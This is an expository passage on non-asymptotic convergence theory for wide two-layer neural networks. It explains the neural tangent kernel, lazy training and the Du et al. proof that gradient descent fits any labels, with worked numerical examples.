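# Finite-width guarantees for training and generalisation in wide, randomly initialised neural networks

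## Wide networks, random initialisation and what the guarantees state

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a predicted label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest kind has one hidden layer of m neurons, where m is called the width. Each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and changing them in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers the error on n labelled examples.

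Since 2018, researchers have proved a series of guarantees for gradient descent when the width m is large but finite. These guarantees are non-asymptotic, meaning that each gives an explicit width, sample size and training time at which the error falls below a stated level with high probability over the random initialisation. They were needed because older theory did not explain how well training works in practice. The training error is a non-convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution, yet it usually drives the training error close to zero, even when the data contain no pattern to learn.

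### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing its labels with random ones. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. An Inception network (an architecture designed for images) with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. Two common safeguards against overfitting, a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images, raised this test accuracy to 89.05%, so the safeguards account for little of the difference between 10% and 86%.

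A plain network much closer to the ones in the theorems, with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, Zhang and colleagues got 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels without retuning. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels.

The result undercuts the classical explanation of why learning works, which bounds the gap between training and test error by the richness of the class of functions the method can return. Rademacher complexity measures this richness as the average degree to which functions in the class can match random plus-or-minus labels on the given inputs. If a network can fit random labels perfectly, its class has complexity close to the maximum of 1, and the bound then allows any test error. The same network and training method generalise with true labels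 but not with random ones, so an explanation has to involve the labels.

The puzzle is still debated. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that many recent explanations rely on training preferring "simple" solutions, without a theorem that connects this simplicity to test error. The finite-width results on test error do supply such theorems, but often under strong assumptions. Experiments in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that a network first trained on random labels can learn a later task better, or under some conditions worse, so fitting random labels is not pure memorisation.

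### The network and its training

Most of the theory starts from a two-layer network, meaning one hidden layer and one output layer:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input with d coordinates, w_r is the weight vector of neuron r, a_r is its output weight, and σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active on an input when w_r·x is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved one of the first finite-width results for this network. They drew every coordinate of w_r from a standard Gaussian, chose each a_r to be +1 or −1 at random, and trained only the w_r.

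For regression the usual training loss is the squared loss, L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)², summed over the n examples. For two-class problems with labels y_i = ±1 it is the logistic loss, Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), which shrinks as each y_i f(x_i) grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient of L from the weights at every step. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, dw_r/dt = −∂L/∂w_r. Many proofs treat gradient flow first because it removes the error from finite steps.

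The loss is non-convex, as a small example shows. Swapping the weight vectors of two neurons with the same output sign does not change the function f. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between the two settings would fit at least as well as they do. But at the midpoint the two neurons are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer neuron and can fit worse.

The factor 1/√m keeps the output at order 1 at initialisation, because the sum then consists of m independent terms with mean zero and has typical size √m. Some proofs make f exactly zero at initialisation by starting the neurons in identical pairs with opposite output signs (coupled initialisation).

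Training error is the error on the n training examples. Test error is the expected error on a fresh example from the same distribution. Excess risk is the expected test loss minus the smallest test loss any predictor could achieve. When the labels are noisy, excess risk is the fairest measure, because no method can reach zero test loss.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that wide networks can learn a task may mean that a good network exists, that gradient descent reaches a low training loss, or that the trained network predicts well on new data, and the proofs differ in each case.

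The easiest guarantee to prove is that a fitting network exists. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs. The construction projects all inputs onto one direction (d weights) so that they fall at different points on a line, places one threshold just before each point (n weights), and solves for n output weights one after the other, which works because each new neuron outputs zero on all the earlier points. For functions on a whole region, the universal approximation theorem guarantees a network close to any continuous target. Andrew Barron's work from the 1990s shows that, for targets with fast enough Fourier decay, the approximation error shrinks like 1/√m whatever the input dimension, as Hanin (2026) explains in *Neural Networks*. None of these results involves training, and Du and colleagues noted that the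 existence of a fitting network does not explain why a randomly initialised method finds it.

Their theorem is of the second type. It assumes that the inputs have unit length, that no two are parallel and that the labels are bounded, and it shows that a wide enough network then reaches zero training loss. Because random labels satisfy these conditions, the theorem explains why the networks in the random-label experiment could fit their training data, but it implies nothing about test error.

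Sterkenburg and colleagues divide the test error of a trained classifier into approximation error, the error of the best function in the available class, and estimation error, how much worse the chosen function is than that best function. A claim of the third type, a theorem on test error, has to control both, and it has to do so for the particular function that gradient descent selects from the many that fit the training data.

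### Kernels and the tangent kernel

The main tool for following that choice is the kernel, which comes from an older part of statistics. A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs such that, for any finite set of inputs, the matrix of its values has no negative eigenvalue. Every kernel is an inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) for some list of features Φ, so it can be read as a measure of similarity.

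Each kernel K defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains all finite sums g(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j). The norm reflects how well a function fits the similarity between inputs as measured by K, and it is large if the function takes very different values at inputs that are nearly identical by that measure.

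Kernels enter neural network theory through the chain rule. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the prediction at any input x changes as

df(x)/dt = Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i)),

where K_t(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the trained weights at time t. This is the tangent kernel, or NTK. The equation is exact at every width. Each training example pulls the prediction at x in proportion to its own remaining error and to the kernel value between the two inputs.

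When only the w_r are trained in the ReLU network above, the tangent kernel is x·x′ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. At random initialisation, as m grows, that fraction approaches the probability that a neuron with Gaussian weights is active on both, which is (π − θ)/(2π) for inputs at an angle θ. The Gram matrix H∞ contains the limiting kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and λ0 is its smallest eigenvalue. Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but it can still be very small. For two unit inputs at a small angle θ, a direct calculation gives λ0 ≈ θ/(2π), so λ0 is about 0.0016 for a pair 0.01 radians apart, and adding more inputs cannot raise it.

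Hanin gives a heuristic for why the kernel matters to optimisation. The loss is complicated as a function of the weights but convex as a function of the n outputs on the training set. With many more weights than examples, one expects that small changes in the weights can move those outputs in any direction, which is possible exactly when the tangent kernel's matrix on the training inputs has no zero eigenvalue. Any point where the gradient vanishes is then a global minimum. This heuristic is based only on a count of dimensions, and the hard part is to show that the eigenvalue condition holds throughout training.

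If the kernel did not change during training, the equation above would be linear and solvable. The training errors would decay exponentially, fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the network also started with zero output and the kernel matrix were invertible, the network would converge to the function with the smallest RKHS norm among those that fit the data. This is classical kernel regression, and statisticians know how to bound its test error.

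### The infinite-width theorem and its limits

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this happens in the limit of infinite width. Their networks may have any fixed number of layers, with Gaussian initial weights and a factor of one over the square root of the width at each layer. At initialisation, the tangent kernel is random at any finite width, but as the hidden widths tend to infinity it converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In the same limit, the kernel stays fixed during training up to any fixed time T, provided the total size of the error signal up to T stays bounded, as it does for the squared loss. This training result requires a twice-differentiable nonlinearity and so does not formally cover ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues doubted that the smoothness was necessary.

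The theorem guarantees that for any tolerance there is a width beyond which the kernel moves less than that tolerance. It does not give that width, so it provides no bound for a particular network. The width could be a thousand or too large to be physically possible, and it may depend on the data, the training time and the depth, all of which stay fixed while the width grows. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022), states the limit in an even more restrictive form, in which the layers become infinitely wide one after another, which no real network resembles.

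Limits can also be misleading when several quantities are large at once. Hanin's example is linear regression with a million samples and three million features. The test error depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so if one goes to infinity before the other, the resulting model is unlike the original. Similarly, deviations from the infinite-width limit in random networks grow with the ratio of depth to width, so a width that is large enough for two layers may be too small for a hundred.

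Some recent work bounds the distance between a finite-width network and its infinite-width limit. At infinite width, a random network behaves as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) gives bounds with explicit constants on this distance at initialisation, for arbitrary finite sets of inputs. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) gives bounds of this kind for trained networks at any positive training time. These bounds hold at finite width, but they only compare a network with its limit and don't establish whether the limit predicts well.

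### How far one neuron moves

The kernel stays still because each neuron barely moves, and a short calculation shows that this comes from the factor 1/√m. Write the output as f(x) = α Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with α equal to either 1/√m or 1/m, and run gradient flow at speed η. Neuron r then moves with velocity

dw_r/dt = η α a_r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i,

where the sum covers the examples on which the neuron is active. For a fixed data set the sum has order 1 at the start, so the neuron's speed has order ηα.

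Each neuron changes the output by its own movement times another factor α, which gives ηα². The sign a_r enters through both the neuron's velocity and the output, and since a_r² = 1, the m contributions add up instead of cancelling. The output therefore changes at a rate of order ηα²m. For the training speed not to depend on the width, this rate must be of order 1, which fixes the learning rate at η = 1/(α²m). Each neuron's movement, ηα, is then of order 1/(αm).

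| | Output scaling 1/√m | Output scaling 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the random start | order 1 | order 1/√m |
| Matching learning rate | order 1 | order m |
| Movement of one neuron while the output changes by order 1 | order 1/√m | order 1 |

Under the first scaling, a neuron in a network of 10,000 moves by roughly 0.01 during training, compared with an initial response of about 1 to a unit-length input. The set of inputs that activate it hardly changes, and neither does the tangent kernel. The output still changes by order 1 because the 10,000 small movements are coordinated, so their effects add up. Under the second scaling, every neuron moves a distance comparable to its initial response, so the features Φ also change and no fixed kernel describes the training.

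In the kernel regime, the tangent kernel stays almost constant during training. Feature learning occurs when the hidden weights move enough to change the representation. There is also an infinite-width limit under the 1/m scaling, but it is a differential equation for the whole distribution of neurons.

### Lazy training is a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the kernel regime its other name, lazy training, and showed that width is not its real cause. They compared two relative changes over one small gradient step: the fall in the loss, and the change in the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed much, the network follows its own linearisation, the straight-line approximation to f around the initial weights. For the squared loss this happens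 when the quantity

κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is small at the start, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output in the weights. Multiply the output of any smooth model by a large constant c, with zero output at the start, and κ shrinks like 1/c. The weights then need to move only a distance of order 1/c over a fixed training time. So almost any parametric model becomes lazy if one scales its output up, whatever its size.

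For two-layer networks with smooth neurons and output scaling α(m), Chizat and colleagues bounded the expected κ by a constant times (1/√m + 1/(m α(m))). With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens, so training must become lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1. The criterion agrees with the neuron-by-neuron calculation.

They also tested whether lazy training gives good test performance. In one experiment, a "teacher" network with three neurons and 100-dimensional inputs generated the labels. As they widened the trained network, its test loss became high with 1/√m scaling and stayed near zero with 1/m scaling. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 image network classified 89.7% of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it into the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

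Part of the gap in the image results comes from poor optimisation rather than from fixed features. The lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% accuracy on its own training data because its linearised problem was badly conditioned. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. The teacher experiment is cleaner evidence that the two regimes generalise differently.

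The lazy (kernel) and rich regimes have no sharp border at a given finite width. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) moved a 200-neuron network between them by changing only the constant that multiplies its output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a single "richness" scale along which behaviour changes smoothly at finite width and jumps only in the infinite-width limit. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), unequal initial scales in the two layers can also push a nonlinear network towards either regime. A finite-width theorem in the kernel regime must therefore prove that the network is wide enough, or its output scale large enough, for the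 kernel to stay nearly fixed during training.

### What a guarantee trades off

Du and colleagues' theorem for gradient flow has the usual form of these guarantees. Suppose the inputs have unit length, the labels are bounded and λ0 is positive. If the width is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation, the squared training error at every time t is at most exp(−λ0 t) times its initial value.

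The guarantee allows a failure probability δ because an unlucky random initialisation can always leave the neurons badly placed. Here, reducing δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the required width by a thousand. Du and colleagues attributed this steep dependence partly to their use of the simplest probability inequalities, and expected sharper ones to weaken it.

Training time determines both how small the error becomes and how long the proof must control the weights. This theorem holds for all times, whereas Jacot and colleagues' limit holds up to a fixed T. In Chizat and colleagues' comparison between a network and its linearisation, the constants grow exponentially with training time for general losses and quadratically for the squared loss.

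Increasing the sample size n gives the network more constraints to fit. In this theorem, doubling n multiplies the required width by 64, even if λ0 does not fall. But the network also needs enough examples to achieve low test error, so a theorem that covers both training and prediction must use a width and a sample size that meet both requirements.

Real data almost always satisfy the condition on λ0, because real inputs are almost never exactly parallel, but the width the theorem requires grows as 1/λ0⁴. For the two inputs in the earlier example, which are 0.01 radians apart, this factor is more than 10¹¹.

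Theorems that bound test error must also restrict the target, the rule that connects inputs to labels. Some assume that the target has a small norm in the RKHS of the tangent kernel. Others assume that the tangent features separate the two classes by a margin, or that the target depends on the input only through a few unknown directions. Whether a nearly fixed kernel is enough, or the neurons' weights have to change substantially during training, depends largely on which assumption is made.

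## The proof that a nearly fixed kernel makes gradient descent fit the data

The convergence proof by Du and colleagues has to resolve a circular dependence. The training error falls exponentially as long as the tangent kernel stays close to its initial value. The kernel stays close as long as no neuron moves far, and no neuron moves far as long as the error falls quickly. The proof writes each dependence as an inequality and shows that, at a large enough width, all three inequalities hold throughout training.

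The setting is again the two-layer ReLU network with output scaling 1/√m and squared loss, in which training changes only the hidden weights w_r.

### The equation for the predictions

Let u(t) be the vector of the network's n predictions on the training inputs at time t, and y the vector of labels. Written for all training inputs at once, the tangent-kernel equation for gradient flow becomes

du/dt = H(t)(y − u).

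The n × n matrix H(t) has the entries

H_ij(t) = x_i·x_j × (fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j at time t).

So H(t) depends on the weights only through the activation pattern, the list of which neurons are active on which inputs. A neuron's weights can change without affecting H(t), as long as the neuron does not switch on or off for any training input.

The squared error then satisfies

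d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)·H(t)(y − u) ≤ −2 λmin(H(t)) ‖y − u‖²,

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. If λmin(H(t)) never falls below λ0/2, the squared error at time t is at most exp(−λ0 t) times its initial value, which is the conclusion of the theorem. Everything else in the proof serves to keep that eigenvalue above λ0/2.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, contrast this method with proofs that track the weights and show that the gradient stays large while the loss is large. Tracking the predictions helps because there are only n of them and the loss is a simple quadratic function of them.

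### Two inputs at 60 degrees

The smallest interesting case has two unit inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, or π/3. Each neuron is active on a given input with probability 1/2, so the diagonal entries of the infinite-width matrix H∞ are 1/2. The probability of being active on both inputs is (π − π/3)/(2π) = 1/3, and x_1·x_2 = 1/2, so the off-diagonal entries are 1/6:

H∞ = [1/2, 1/6; 1/6, 1/2].

Its eigenvalues are 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, for the direction (1, 1), and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, for the direction (1, −1), so λ0, the smaller of the two, is 1/3. If the kernel stayed at H∞, the sum of the two errors would decay like exp(−2t/3) and their difference like exp(−t/3). At t = 10 the sum would have fallen to 0.13% of its initial value and the difference only to 3.6%. A third of the neurons are active on both inputs, so training on one input also moves the prediction on the other in the same direction.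 This speeds up training when both predictions are too low and slows it when one has to rise and the other to fall.

At a general angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the smallest eigenvalue is λ0 = 1/2 − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π). It falls to zero as the inputs align, and the factor 1/λ0⁴ in the theorem's width requirement grows accordingly:

| Angle between the inputs | Off-diagonal entry | λ0 | 1/λ0⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
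| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 16 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 | 81 |
| 30° | 0.361 | 0.139 | about 2,700 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.0350 | about 670,000 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.0029 | about 15 billion |
| 0° | 0.500 | 0 | infinite |

At an angle of zero, the two inputs are identical, so no function can fit both if their labels differ. The direction with eigenvalue zero is the difference between the two errors.

### Why non-parallel inputs are enough

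For n inputs there is no such simple formula. To prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, Du and colleagues assign to each input x_i a function of the weight vector w,

φ_i(w) = x_i 1{w·x_i ≥ 0},

where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. Then H∞_ij is the average of φ_i(w)·φ_j(w) over Gaussian w. For any coefficients c_1, ..., c_n, the quantity Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j H∞_ij is then the average of ‖Σ_i c_i φ_i(w)‖². It can be zero only if Σ_i c_i φ_i(w) vanishes for almost every w.

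Each φ_i jumps from 0 to x_i across the hyperplane w·x_i = 0 and is constant on each side. Non-parallel inputs have different hyperplanes, so the hyperplane of x_i contains a point z that lies on none of the others. Near z, every function except φ_i is constant. If the weighted sum is zero on both sides of the hyperplane, its jump c_i x_i is zero, so c_i = 0. The same holds for every i, so H∞ has no zero eigenvalue.

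This argument gives no lower bound on λ0, but *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) does. Let s be the smallest distance from one input to another input or its negative. The smallest eigenvalue is at least of order s², up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the dimension. It is also at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. The paper's kernel includes the output weights, which can only raise the eigenvalue, so the upper bound also holds for λ0.

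For n inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, Karhadkar and colleagues show that the eigenvalue λ0 lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. In three dimensions that is between 1/n² and 1/n. The eigenvalue shrinks as n grows because the closest points get closer together, and it stays at order 1 only if d grows at least like log n. When d is fixed, the required width n⁶/λ0⁴ therefore grows faster than n⁶. In three dimensions it grows at least like n¹⁰, up to logarithms. Some later results avoid λ0 altogether. For example, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves test-error bounds for deep ReLU networks without any assumption on the Gram matrix.

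### The kernel at the random start

A finite network's initial kernel, H(0), differs randomly from H∞. Each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, and its expected value is the corresponding entry of H∞. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ all n² entries are within 4√(log(n/δ)/m) of their expected values.

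The proof needs a statement about eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can change by more than the spectral norm of the perturbation (the most it can stretch a unit vector), and this norm is at most n times the largest entry. To bring H(0) within λ0/4 of H∞ it is therefore enough that

4n √(log(n/δ)/m) ≤ λ0/4, or m ≥ 256 (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ).

The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then at least 3λ0/4.

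This step requires relatively little width. With 10,000 neurons and the two inputs at 60 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.005 for the diagonal entries of H(0) and about 0.002 for the off-diagonal entry, whereas λ0/4 is about 0.083.

### How many activations can change

H(t) is harder to control after training has begun. Suppose no weight vector w_r has moved further than R from its starting point. Because x_i has unit length, the pre-activation w_r·x_i has changed by at most R, so neuron r can have switched on or off for x_i only if its initial pre-activation was between −R and R.

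The initial pre-activation is a standard Gaussian variable, whose density is at most 1/√(2π). The probability that it lies within R of zero is therefore at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. If every neuron's weight vector stays within 0.01 of its initial value, fewer than 1% of the neuron–input pairs are expected to be at risk of a change, whatever the width.

An entry H_ij can change only through neurons at risk on x_i or on x_j, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Du and colleagues add this up over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

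‖H − H(0)‖ ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π) δ).

The right-hand side is at most λ0/4 if R = cδλ0/n² with c = √(2π)/16 ≈ 0.16. The smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ0/4 at initialisation, so it remains at least λ0/2.

The trained weights depend on the initial ones, so one cannot treat them as a fresh random sample. The bound therefore counts all neurons that could change anywhere within distance R of initialisation. This count depends only on the initial weights, and the result covers every position that training might reach within that distance.

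The idea that wide ReLU networks have stable activation patterns comes from Li and Liang (2018), *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. They studied networks trained to classify data from well-separated clusters, using stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. They compared the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" in which each neuron keeps its initial on/off state on each input. The two agree exactly for most neurons for a limited number of steps, which grows with the network's width.

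Their width requirement grows polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so their result does not guarantee convergence to zero error at any finite width. Du and colleagues removed this dependence by using the exponential decay of the squared loss.

### From a shrinking error to a bound on movement

Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above λ0/2 up to time t. The squared error has then decayed at least like exp(−λ0 s) for s up to t, and its square root, ‖y − u(s)‖, at least like exp(−λ0 s/2). Each example on which a neuron is active pushes it with strength |y_i − u_i(s)|/√m, so its speed is at most

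(1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i(s)| ≤ √(n/m) ‖y − u(s)‖,

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Integrating this speed over time bounds the total distance that any neuron has travelled:

R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

The integral stays finite however long training lasts, because the exponential decay contributes at most 2/λ0, so the theorem holds for all times. If the error were bounded but did not decay, the distance could grow in proportion to t, and the proof would work only up to some finite time.

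Each neuron moves less as the network gets wider, but the bound on the movement of all the weights together does not depend on the width. This total movement, measured as the square root of the sum of the neurons' squared distances, is at most √m R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/λ0.

### Closing the loop

As long as every neuron stays within distance R of its starting point, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2 and the error decays exponentially. This decay in turn keeps every neuron within R′ of its start. Suppose that R′ < R and that some neuron reaches distance R. Since the weights move continuously, there is a first time t_0 at which this happens. All neurons were within R until then, so the error decayed exponentially up to t_0, and every neuron is within R′ of its start at t_0. This contradicts the assumption that one of them is at distance R. So no neuron ever reaches distance R, and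 the error decays exponentially for all time.

What remains is to choose m so that R′ < R. Inserting the two expressions gives

2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ0) < cδλ0/n²,

and solving for m gives

m > (4/c²) n⁵ ‖y − u(0)‖² / (λ0⁴ δ²).

Each initial prediction has mean zero and variance of order 1, and the labels are bounded, so the expected squared initial error ‖y − u(0)‖² is of order n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this bound gives m of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), as the theorem requires. A good H(0), few neurons at risk and a moderate initial error can each fail to occur with probability δ, so the proof uses δ/3 in place of δ to keep the total failure probability at most δ. This changes only the constant.

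The exponents come from separate places:

| Source | Factor in m |
|---|---|
| Allowed movement R, of order δλ0/n² | n⁴/(λ0²δ²) |
| Up to n examples push on each neuron | n |
| Neurons keep moving for a time of order 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
| Initial squared error, of order n/δ | n/δ |

The largest share comes from the allowed movement. The proof bounds the spectral norm of H − H(0) by the sum of the absolute values of its n² entries, as if every entry changed in the worst possible direction.

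With the constants included, the proof requires about 1.3 billion neurons even for two examples, if the inputs are 60 degrees apart, the labels are ±1, and each use of Markov's inequality is allowed a 10% failure probability. The allowed movement R is then about 0.0013, and the bound on the actual movement, about 46/√m, must not exceed it. The condition for a good H(0) alone would require about 28,000 neurons. Coupled initialisation, which makes the network's initial output exactly zero, removes the randomness in the initial error and one of the three powers of δ. This lowers the requirement in the example to about 84 million.

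Du and colleagues tested the mechanism, though not the constants, on 1,000 random inputs from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with Gaussian labels. As they increased the width, the training loss fell faster, a smaller share of activations changed, and the largest distance that any neuron moved shrank. All three trends agree with the proof. The factor n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for this data set, so the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, and the mechanism evidently sets in at much smaller widths than the proof can show.

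### Steps of finite size

Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent, and for ReLU it can be ambiguous because the derivative of max(z, 0) is undefined at zero. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gives an example with one neuron and one data point in which the flow has two solutions, one where the network never changes and one where it trains. Both arise as limits of smooth approximations to ReLU, with different slopes at zero. Gradient descent does not have this ambiguity, since its update is an explicit formula once the slope at zero is fixed by convention.

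Du and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent requires the same width as before, up to constants, and a step size η of order λ0/n². Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. The proof is by induction. If the error has shrunk at this rate so far, summing the steps shows that each neuron has moved at most 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0), which is twice the bound for gradient flow. This bound must be smaller than R.

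The new difficulty is that a neuron can switch on or off in the middle of a step, so that u(k+1) − u(k) is no longer exactly ηH(k)(y − u(k)). For each input, the proof sets aside the neurons whose initial pre-activation was smaller than R. All the others respond linearly to the step and contribute exactly what the kernel predicts. The ones set aside are few, and since ReLU never changes faster than its argument, their effect is limited. Expanding the square gives

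‖y − u(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²) ‖y − u(k)‖²,

with C a constant. The term −ηλ0 is the progress that the kernel guarantees. The two terms with R come from the neurons set aside, and together they are at most ηλ0/4 if the constant in R is small enough. The last term is the usual overshoot of a finite step, and it is at most ηλ0/4 if η ≤ λ0/(4n²). This leaves 1 − ηλ0/2.

The step size is conservative. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, η = λ0/(4n²) is 1/48, and the theorem guarantees that the squared error falls by a factor of 100 after about 1,300 steps. If the kernel stayed at H∞, a step size of 1 would multiply the two error components by 1/3 and 2/3 at each step and achieve the same reduction in six steps.

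### Training both layers

In practice the output weights a_r also change. Du and colleagues extended the gradient-flow proof to this case, where the predictions follow

du/dt = (H(t) + G(t))(y − u).

H(t) now weights each neuron by a_r(t)². The new matrix G(t) comes from the output weights and has entries (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x_i) σ(w_r·x_j). It has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only speed up the decay. The proof drops it, which lowers the guaranteed decay rate. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, a direct calculation gives about 0.20 for the smallest eigenvalue of G at infinite width. Including G would raise the slower decay rate of the errors from 0.33 to 0.53.

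The proof must now also show that the output weights stay near ±1, because H(t) depends on them. Each output weight moves at a speed proportional to its neuron's output, and a few of the m neurons start with unusually large outputs. Over all neurons and inputs, the largest initial pre-activation is of order √log(mn/δ). This adds a factor log(m/δ) to the required width, so m appears on both sides of the width condition. Any large enough m still satisfies the condition, because the logarithm grows so slowly. The rest of the argument proceeds as before, except that the w_r and the a_r must each stay within their own radius of their initial values. The guaranteed rate of decay does not change.

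### A machine-checked version

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out an argument of this type in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers two-layer networks with both layers trained, coupled initialisation and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. It assumes λ0 > 0, where λ0 is that of the kernel for both layers. The squared error is then at most exp(−λ0 t/2) times its initial value.

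Zhu proved that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal proofs usually assume. For the circular step, the version submitted for review still assumed the bound on each neuron's movement. Zhu later derived the bound from a first-exit argument like the one above.

Smoothness changes the width requirement. When a neuron with a smooth nonlinearity moves a distance R, its contribution to the kernel is certain to change by at most order R, so the proof doesn't need to count the neurons whose activation might flip or use Markov's inequality. The spectral norm of the kernel's change is at most of order nR, compared with n²R/δ for ReLU. The condition on movement then requires a width of order n⁴/λ0⁴, with no power of δ.

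The required width is still impractically large. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimated λ0 at between 0.048 and 0.066, and the theorem then requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. The condition for a good kernel at initialisation requires only about 2 × 10⁸. As in the ReLU proof, nearly all of the required width comes from controlling the kernel during training.

### Why the proof also covers random labels

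The labels enter the argument only through the size of the initial error ‖y − u(0)‖. The matrix H∞, its eigenvalue λ0 and the allowed movement R depend only on the inputs. If the labels are ±1, replacing them with random signs leaves ‖y‖² = n unchanged, so the theorem gives the same width and rate of decay.

With the two inputs at 60 degrees, for example, the proof guarantees that the squared error decays at least as fast as exp(−t/3), for both the labels (1, 1) and the labels (1, −1). With zero initial output and a fixed kernel, the error would actually decay like exp(−4t/3) for (1, 1) and exp(−2t/3) for (1, −1). The labels therefore affect the speed, but the proof uses only the worst case. Arora and colleagues note that the early convergence proofs do not distinguish good labels from random ones.

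Other proofs of this kind also apply to arbitrary labels. Li and Liang noted that their method can fit such labels if one treats every training input as its own cluster, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved that a smaller width is enough to fit any labels.

The inputs need no structure either. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pixels of their images with Gaussian noise, and convolutional networks still reached zero training error. The theorem's guarantee can be better for noise than for real photographs. Independent high-dimensional noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, which keeps λ0 large, whereas a collection of photographs is likely to contain some that closely resemble each other, which can make λ0 small.

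The theorem alone cannot guarantee a test error below one half, because its assumptions also hold when all labels, including those of new examples, are independent coin tosses. In that case, every predictor is wrong on half of the new examples on average.

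## How wide the network must be

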